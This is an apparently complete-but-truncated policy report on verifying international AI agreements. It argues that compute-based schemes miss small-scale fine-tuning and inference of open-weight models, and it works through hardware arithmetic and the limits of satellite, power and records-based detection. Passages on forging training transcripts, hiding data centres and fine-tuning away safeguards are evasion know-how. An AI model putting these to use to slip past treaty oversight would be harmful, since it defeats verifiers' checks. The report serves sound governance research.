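# Verifying AI agreements when fine-tuning and inference need little compute

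## Why verification has been built around large training runs

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit states to limit how they and the companies on their territory develop and use advanced AI systems. Some proposals would cap the size of new models, while others would let developers build them but require safety tests before release. Either kind needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Most published designs track the very large amount of specialised computing hardware needed to build a new frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its day). Running or adapting a finished model can take far less hardware, and the designs mostly don't cover it.

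### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network text, images or other data, compares its outputs with what the data contain, and adjusts the weights so that the next outputs fit slightly better. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. Researchers measure the computation involved in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers, and they call computing power in general "compute".

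*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller amount of data to give it a new skill or manner, typically needs much less compute than the original run. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. A single answer takes very little compute, and one user's total can be tiny, but popular services produce so many answers that inference already used most of the world's AI compute when the paper was written.

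Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and fine-tune it without the developer's permission or knowledge, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A developer can later take a published file down but cannot recall the copies.

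### Provers and verifiers

Verification as a discipline comes from arms control. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) defined it as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. States can do this alone or through an agreed system of inspections. The panel wanted verification to deter cheating, build confidence, and detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond. It also advised states to define their obligations, where circumstances allow, in a form they can effectively verify. A treaty drafted on that advice will tend to cover things that inspectors can see and count.

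Work on AI borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks. In an agreement between states, the prover would be a government answering for its own laboratories and companies, and the verifier would be another government or an international agency. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a prover that stands to gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This prover may employ government hackers, and it can access its own chips unsupervised for as long as it wants. It also has legitimate secrets (weights, training data, code), so the verifier cannot simply demand to see everything.

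### Why compute became the thing to check

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute because chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms, data and trained models are information, which is easy to share and hard to confine. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can also withhold chips, which is impossible with a file that is already circulating. And because chips have known speeds, an inspector who knows how many there are and how long they ran can calculate the maximum FLOP they could have performed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

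The supply chain also makes verification easier, because very few firms can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI tally of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace only 15.7 million to an owning company.

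Other inputs to AI development are harder to account for than compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that electricity has too many other uses, and that algorithms and data take up too little physical space.

Verification has focused on training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. A limit on training compute therefore works as a rough limit on capability, though people disagree about how rough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting frontier development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy in the *Summary* of its verification work. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to restrict algorithms and data as well, since progress in either can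 cancel out a restriction on chips.

Early research on verification focused on large training runs. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten methods, from satellite images to customs records, for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Neither violation includes using a model that already exists.

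### Shavit's framework

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for criminals, with differences in at most the code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different configuration, material for bombs. Nuclear inspectors therefore had to learn what the centrifuges were doing as well as where they were. Shavit's proposal applies the same approach to AI chips, and most later designs share its main parts.

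The process begins on the chip, where firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, interrupts the work at random moments (about once every ten days in Shavit's worked example) and takes a snapshot of whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory. The prover stores the snapshot, and the chip stores a hash of it, a short string computed from the data that, for practical purposes, no other data would produce. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

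Next the prover declares its training runs and stores a transcript of each, containing the training data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the weights. When a hash appears in a chip's log, the prover must supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The verifier then repeats short stretches of that training on a computer that both sides trust and checks that the results match. If they match, the verifier learns how large the run was and what kind of data went into it, while the raw data stay confidential. The scheme is vulnerable to forged transcripts. Shavit concedes that the existing methods for recognising forgeries were rules of thumb, and other researchers had already fooled some of these methods.

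To prevent a forgery in which a prover reports one long run as several short ones, Shavit suggests that every run should start from random weights generated in a known way. This precaution fits fine-tuning badly, because a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from someone else's finished weights and normally has no transcript showing how they were trained.

Inspectors then check the chips themselves, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features. They draw a random sample and examine it on site or at a neutral location: the serial number, the logged hashes, any sign of tampering. A single incriminating chip is enough, and this keeps the numbers manageable. Suppose the prover owns C chips, each performing *a* FLOP a day, and the agreement forbids runs above H FLOP. Snapshots from the first H FLOP of a run prove nothing, since the prover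 could have stopped there, so the guarantee covers runs of at least 2H, which contain H FLOP of forbidden work. If that work takes T days it occupies at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC), and a chip that took part holds a snapshot from those days with probability 1 − e^(−fT), where f is the average number of snapshots a day. Call the product of these two probabilities q. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n, so catching the run with probability p requires

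n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Shavit gives figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, assuming chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor launched in 2022.

| Training run | Total FLOP | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
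| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The larger the training run, the fewer chips inspectors have to check. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of H100s), which is more than the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025.

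Detecting smaller amounts of forbidden work requires more inspections. With the same settings, the formula gives as many inspections per month as there are chips when the forbidden work takes about 73 H100-days, which is what two or three H100s do in a month. Below that size, random sampling has no advantage over inspecting every chip, and much fine-tuning uses less compute than that.

Sampling also requires the verifier to know about all the chips. The last part of the framework is therefore a directory of chip owners, which an international consortium would build by monitoring production and tracking every chip to its buyer. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with small enough features. If a batch went missing in transit, its last holder would be accountable. Chips sold before the system existed are harder to monitor because many lack the necessary security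 features and governments may be unable to find them. Shavit acknowledges that these unmonitored chips limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

### Six layers, for thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues extended the aim from training to deployment. In their scheme, the prover declares how it uses its compute, and the verifier must guard against four kinds of violation. A declaration may be false, or it may be true and describe something the agreement forbids. Undeclared uses might take place inside a data centre the verifier knows about, or on chips it doesn't know about. The verifier has to address all four because a sensible cheat will choose whichever is least well guarded, but researchers can still work on them separately. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers accounting for known clusters and leaves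 undeclared hardware out of scope.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to address these four faults. Each layer is a family of methods that could in principle cover all four on its own. The first is security features inside the AI chips. Two more use devices attached from outside: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure power consumption and similar signals. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies. These three could start fairly soon, but the technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state.

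All of this applies to "large-scale" activity, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. They chose this limit because checking smaller uses would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also take more precise instruments, since it is hard to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise using methods that rely on sampling and approximation. They doubt that sensors could detect a small deployment, because it would fall within the margin of error, or that whistleblowers and interviews could expose one, because so few people would need to know about it. Chip features and network taps might do better by verifying that a model's weights stay encrypted and never leave monitored chips, but this only helps if the weights are still secret.

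### What the threshold leaves out

Once an open-weight model is released, the large training run is already over. It may have happened before the agreement came into force or in a country that never joined it. Others can then fine-tune and run the model with far less compute than thousands of chips running for months. Shavit says that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards, and that small-scale fine-tuning can do substantial harm. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

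Verification proposals leave out small-scale compute partly on principle. Shavit considers it ethically unacceptable to police what individuals do on their own computers, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance to protect privacy, though they accept that small uses posing major risks will need another remedy. Another reason is strategic. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier every year as chips and algorithms improve, and think preventing them indefinitely is probably not viable. They therefore want verification to focus on the frontier, so that governments understand each new capability and can prepare defences before it spreads.

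That plan is reasonable when a developer keeps its model's weights private. It depends on a delay between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available, and a developer who publishes a frontier model's weights on the day of its release eliminates that delay. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. A government could declare every large cluster it owns, pass every inspection, and still have a small team adapt a downloaded model for a forbidden purpose on a few chips.

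## What it takes to run and fine-tune an open model

To run a downloaded model, a small team needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to make the model worth using. Fine-tuning it takes additional computation. Developers of open models publish the models' sizes, so anyone can estimate these requirements with a few multiplications.

### Memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chips have to read weights from memory for every token. Reading them from a disk, or from a server's ordinary memory, is slow. Most set-ups therefore keep the whole model in the fast memory attached to the AI chips, and the amount required is roughly

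memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + stored context.

Developers have traditionally stored weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits. In a common 4-bit format, 32 neighbouring weights share a scale factor, and each weight takes one of at most 16 values on that scale. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually slightly at 8 bits and more at 4. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, limits this loss by simulating 4-bit weights during post-training, so that training corrects for the rounding errors. It publishes Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, according to the *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, the site where most developers release their weights.

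Using fewer bits per weight also lets a model run on older chips. LLM Stats, a catalogue of AI models, lists the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 3 (675 billion weights) as fitting on one machine with H200 or B200 chips, and the 4-bit version on one with older H100s or A100s. Such machines usually hold eight chips.

The table applies the formula to four open models available in November 2026, leaving out the stored context.

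| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 1.1 TB | 0.55 TB | 0.28 TB |

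The sizes come from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page, Mistral (2026) and DeepSeek (2026). Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the 4-bit column, because the scale factors take up space and developers keep some layers at higher precision. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files total 1.56 TB, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the chip rental company Spheron.

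The stored context is the other part of the formula. While processing a prompt, the software saves intermediate results for each token so it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. In many models the store grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own. Its size is the number of layers, times the numbers saved per layer for each token, times the bytes per number, times the conversation's length in tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 61 layers and saves 512 numbers in each, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*. At one byte per number, a million tokens would take about 31 GB. But about half the layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and the others merge every 128, which reduces the total to roughly 4 GB.

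The memory needed for long contexts used to be a serious obstacle on small hardware, but developers are steadily reducing it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much chip memory for its stored context as the previous generation, and DeepSeek says the store is 437 times smaller than in its first model. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a store that stays the same size as the conversation grows.

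### Speed

When one person uses a model, the chips spend little of their time on arithmetic. Moving the weights out of memory takes longer, so an upper limit on speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

All four models in the table are mixtures of experts, in which most of the weights belong to small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them, whereas an older, "dense" model uses every weight for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that family of models, describes a design that adds shared experts, which process every token. In each layer of V4 Pro, the router chooses 6 of 384 experts, and the layer also uses one shared expert. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, plus two shared experts.

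An H200 has 141 GB of memory and can read 4.8 TB a second, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a supercomputing centre. Eight of them can read 38.4 TB a second. If V4 Pro were dense, they would have to read all 0.8 TB of its weights for each token and could produce at most 48 tokens a second. But only 49 billion weights are active for each token, at half a byte each, so the chips read about 25 GB and the limit rises above 1,500 tokens a second. All the experts still have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, so the number of chips a user needs depends on the total number of weights.

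### Kimi K3.1 Pro, worked through

Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the largest models that anyone can download. Moonshot published its weights on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In its 4-bit form, the model needs two machines with eight H200s each, which gives each machine 1,128 GB of memory. It would need three of these machines at 8 bits and would nearly fill five at 16 bits.

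Newer chips have more memory: Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, so a machine with eight of them has about 2.3 TB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that K3 can "barely fit" on one such machine and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. K3 is the same size as K3.1 Pro, which Spheron says it has run on a single eight-B300 machine. Nvidia's deployment guides use more hardware (32 H200s, or 16 of either of two newer chips), which leaves room for the contexts of many simultaneous users.

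The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for a single user of K3 on 16 GB300s, a version of the B300. The theoretical limit is much higher. It equals the chips' combined memory bandwidth, about 128 TB a second, divided by the size of the active weights, which would take 52 GB at 4 bits or 208 GB at 16. K3 mixes the two, so the limit is between 600 and 2,500 tokens a second. Most of the difference is overhead, because each token passes through 93 layers in turn and the chips have to exchange results along the way. The formula is most accurate for a model on one or two chips and overestimates the speed of one spread over many.

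Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost speed. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. This raised the measured speed to 370 tokens a second. It works best on predictable text. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in programming and about 2.6 in creative writing. Even the slower speed, 118 tokens a second, is far faster than anyone can read.

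Prices are harder to establish than sizes. A user in Hugging Face's *System requirements?* discussion says K3 needs at least 35 H100s, costing $875,000 to $1.4 million, but gives no source. The implied price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip is plausible, but the 4-bit file needs fewer than 35 chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 20 would barely hold the weights. Three eight-chip machines would leave some room for context, and their chips would cost $600,000 to $960,000 at those prices.

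The Russian software company Nodul estimates that renting a server with eight chips costs about 4 million roubles a month, according to CNews' *Nodul запустила DeepSeek V4.1 Flash на 2 видеокартах вместо 8* (2026). This is about 5,500 roubles an hour, or $68 at 80 roubles to the dollar. Two such servers, enough for K3.1 Pro if the chips are H200s, would cost about $137 an hour, or roughly $23,000 a week. Russian prices are probably higher than most, since US export controls forbid the sale of these chips to Russia.

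### Fitting a model on two chips

Nodul's own project shows how far engineering can reduce the requirement. The company wanted to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on two H200 chips, instead of the standard eight, for its programmers' coding agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps). Each chip had to hold half of the model's weights, about 147 GB, plus any stored context, but had only about 139 GB free.

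Nodul's solution relies on the model using some experts far more often than others. Its engineers kept the most used experts on the chips and moved the rest to the server's ordinary memory. When they chose which experts to keep using public statistics, 20 agents running at once each got 17.3 tokens a second, up from 5.4 on the same server before the changes. They then recorded which experts their own coding work used and updated the selection, which raised the speed to 28.1. It reached 36.4 after they gave the experts some of the memory that had been reserved for context and let the software move experts around while running. With 30 agents, each got about 20 tokens a second.

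The company made these measurements itself, on 1,018 requests replayed from real coding sessions, and the arrangement works less well for other kinds of work. But the method doesn't change the model's weights, so the answers should not get worse. Nodul expects to pay 400,000 to 500,000 roubles a month for the two chips, which would serve a team of about 25 people, if it switches them off at night.

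Open models can also run on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, DeepSeek serves V4.1 Flash to its own customers on Huawei processors at 138 tokens a second per stream and has published the inference code.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the same model. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A standard recipe stores each weight in 2 bytes and its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) in another 2. The optimiser, the procedure that makes the adjustments, needs 12 more for a precise 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages of past gradients. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 25.6 TB for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would take 182 H200s, or 23 machines. The training examples need working memory on top of that. Optimisers that use less memory can reduce the total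 considerably, but full fine-tuning of the largest open models still takes a small cluster.

Adapters avoid most of this. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A layer of a model is mostly made of large tables of weights called matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA.

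If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r, called the rank, is small. Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d + k) weights, compared with d × k in W. For a 7,168 × 7,168 matrix and a rank of 16, this is 229,000 weights instead of 51 million, or about 0.45%.

Only the adapter needs gradients and an optimiser. The original weights are only read, so they can stay quantised. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) used this to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on one chip with 48 GB of memory, when ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would have taken more than 780 GB. By the same arithmetic, V4 Pro's frozen weights would take about 0.8 TB. An adapter with 8 billion weights, 0.5% as many as the model, would add 0.13 TB at 16 bytes per weight. Both would fit on one eight-H200 machine, but only just, because the training examples need memory too. The finished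 adapter would be a file of about 16 GB, which might be small enough to send even over a restricted network connection.

An adapter has less room to store what it learns, so it could in principle produce a worse model than full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. On datasets of the size typical for post-training, adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. They did worse when the dataset contained more than they had room for, or when they were attached only to the attention layers (the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another).

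In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes successful behaviour more likely. Even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched full fine-tuning when models were trained this way on mathematics problems. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information the scores contain. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so hundreds of thousands of attempts teach the model less than a tiny adapter can store. Their models were much smaller than Kimi K3 or V4 Pro, so some details may not carry over, but anyone with a modest dataset probably loses little by using an adapter.

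### How much computation fine-tuning takes

Running one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP for each active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much again. The usual estimate is therefore

FLOP = 6 × active weights × tokens.

Fine-tuning V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, on 100 million tokens (about as much text as 800 novels) takes 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 10^8, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 FLOP a second at 16 bits, and training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At this rate, the job would take one H100 about 20 hours, or eight of them two and a half hours. Fine-tuning a mixture of experts on a few chips is often less efficient, so a careful estimate might allow four times as long. Using an adapter saves about a third of the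 computation, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own.

At 40% efficiency, this is less than one H100-day. That is more than 80 times below the point at which Shavit's random inspections stop helping, and thousands of times below the training caps in treaty proposals. Fine-tuning can remove a developer's safeguards from a model, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*.

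Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to generate the text it learns from. Suppose V4 Pro attempts 10,000 problems 16 times each and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.6 billion tokens. Each token takes 2 FLOP per active weight to generate and 6 to learn from. The total is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 18 H100-days at 40% efficiency. In practice it would probably take several times as many H100-days, since generating text uses chips inefficiently.

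Serious attempts to raise a model's general ability take even more compute. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1, one of the first open models trained to reason at length. Guo and colleagues reported in *Nature* (2025) that turning the company's existing base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is equivalent to running 512 chips for 12 days, and they put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. This is far more compute than two rented machines provide, but still below the scale that Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to cover.

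Recent releases suggest that this kind of training can substantially improve a finished model. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41% after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro mostly by further reinforcement learning on K3, but also changed some attention layers. Neither company's announcement gives the number of chips used, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a smaller group could reproduce.

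### How far open models trail closed ones

This matters more if open models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In 2024, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan et al.). In October 2025, it repeated the comparison using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found an average lag of about three months. Loke and Casper (The Wire China, 2026) also describe a consistent lag of a few months.

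The lag varies widely between tasks. IT之家 published a comparison table with the release of K3.1 Pro that includes some of Moonshot's internal tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But it trailed Astra by 38.1% to 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and by 20.7% to 42.4% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. A separate ranking based on real users' sessions with agents placed K3.1 Pro first among open models and thirteenth overall. An agreement concerned with cyberattacks might therefore have more time than the three-month average implies, while one concerned with general programming might have almost none.

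Models that run on consumer hardware reach the same capability a little later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models tend to optimise them for benchmarks. The models that catch up are different from the ones they match, and smaller. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, and K3.1 Pro has more than 40 times as many.

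### What small hardware cannot do

Few of these savings help someone who wants to serve the public on a large scale. Nodul's two H200s supported 30 simultaneous sessions, or 15 per chip. At that rate, a million simultaneous sessions would take about 67,000 H200s. Large operators use their chips more efficiently, since one reading of the weights can serve many users at once, but even with five times as many sessions per chip, they would need more than 13,000. vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide recommends several machines for production traffic, and DeepSeek has invited organisations with about 2,000 chips and a storage cluster to get in touch if they want to deploy V4.1 Flash on a large scale.

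The same limit applies to agents. Two H200s can run 30 agents around the clock at 20 tokens a second each, producing about 52 million tokens a day. That could be enough for a sustained attempt to find flaws in one organisation's software. Running 1,000 agents at that speed would take about 67 H200s, and running 100,000 would take almost 7,000, which would need a data centre that inspectors might be able to find.

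Pretraining, which produces a new model from random weights, takes far more compute than fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, this training takes at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 320,000 times as much as the fine-tuning example. Eight H100s running at 40% efficiency would need 93 years to do that much computation.

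## How small a hidden group of chips can be found

Governments that join an agreement would declare their data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside. A government planning to cheat would leave some chips off its declaration, and the verifier would have to find them without its help. The large open models available in November 2026 can run on two to sixteen H200s, so enforcing a rule on their use would require finding groups of chips that small.

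### Three problems with different breaking points

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a "control regime", in which a verifier monitors what the chips do. They divide the task of achieving this into three sub-problems: preventing escape from the regime (making sure monitored chips do nothing forbidden), preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition (getting every newly made chip into a monitored facility), and detecting hidden capacity (finding the chips that already exist outside the regime).

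They sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings and found that the proposals focus mostly on preventing escape. They then looked for each measure's "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which it stops solving its sub-problem. They expect that agreements will have to lower their thresholds over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

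As the threshold falls, detecting hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors check each chip individually inside a monitored facility, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible, and they can cut the power as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that the parties could halt production if tracking failed. There is no such fallback in a search for hidden chips. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, so there are more buildings to rule out.

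### Satellites and power meters

Commercial satellite images can show details smaller than a metre. Wasil and colleagues consider this enough to identify specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared cameras can also detect waste heat. A government can do all this without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan nuclear inspections.

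A data centre's cooling equipment reveals it. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but draws about 10 MW, nearly all of which becomes heat. It would have an array of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which is unusual for such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

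At 1,000 H100s, operators usually switch to air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of US commercial buildings, so satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

The limit of about 10 MW comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the change in cooling equipment is an independent reason to expect that detection becomes harder at about the same size. Drones and aircraft can take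 sharper pictures, but only of the outside of the building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

A verifier can also look for data centres in electricity records, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most businesses don't. At 10 MW, the candidates include an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses with similar demand in the United States alone. The verifier needs the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own generator won't appear in the utility's records.

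Other sensors help less. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, so monitoring the internet connection reveals little of it. Seismic and acoustic instruments can detect underground cooling machinery, but only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for a general search.

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to do so: building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines data centres on the seabed and says nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,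 although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

### Records and people

Investigators can also start from documents. Epoch AI used permits, company papers and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for very large sites, so a full search should find more. Epoch also identified the owners of 15.7 million chips, but inspectors can't tell from an owner's name which building to visit. It attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

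Customs and bank records might reveal a large purchase. US rules already require banks to report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest they could also flag unusual orders of AI hardware. An order worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be hard to disguise, but the eight H100s in a single server cost about $200,000 to $320,000, an unremarkable purchase for a university or a medium-sized company.

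Hidden chips can also be found through the people who know about them. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a data centre involves researchers, operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might reveal it in an interview. Governments can also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank settled the case for $415 million in 2016. Rewards are less likely to expose a single server, because only three or four people might know about it.

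### One server beside the satellite limit

The table compares these limits with the hardware needed to use an open model. It assumes about 1 kW per chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, though it has more memory.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Power | Times smaller than the satellite limit |
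|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site that satellites find reliably | 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 |
| Site in a 12-metre container | 100 | 100 kW | 100 |
| Two eight-H200 servers (enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits) | 16 | 16 kW | 625 |
| One eight-H100 server | 8 | 8 kW | 1,250 |
| Two H200s (Nodul's set-up for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 2 | 2 kW | 5,000 |
| Workstation with one gaming card | less than 1 | 1 kW or less | more than 10,000 |

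The smallest site that satellites can detect therefore draws about 1,000 times as much power as a single server and at least 10,000 times as much as a workstation. Making satellites ten times more sensitive would make little difference, because an eight-chip server draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Records would have to be almost perfect to reveal a hidden group of eight chips, which is 0.00004% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's tally.

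### Following chips from the factory

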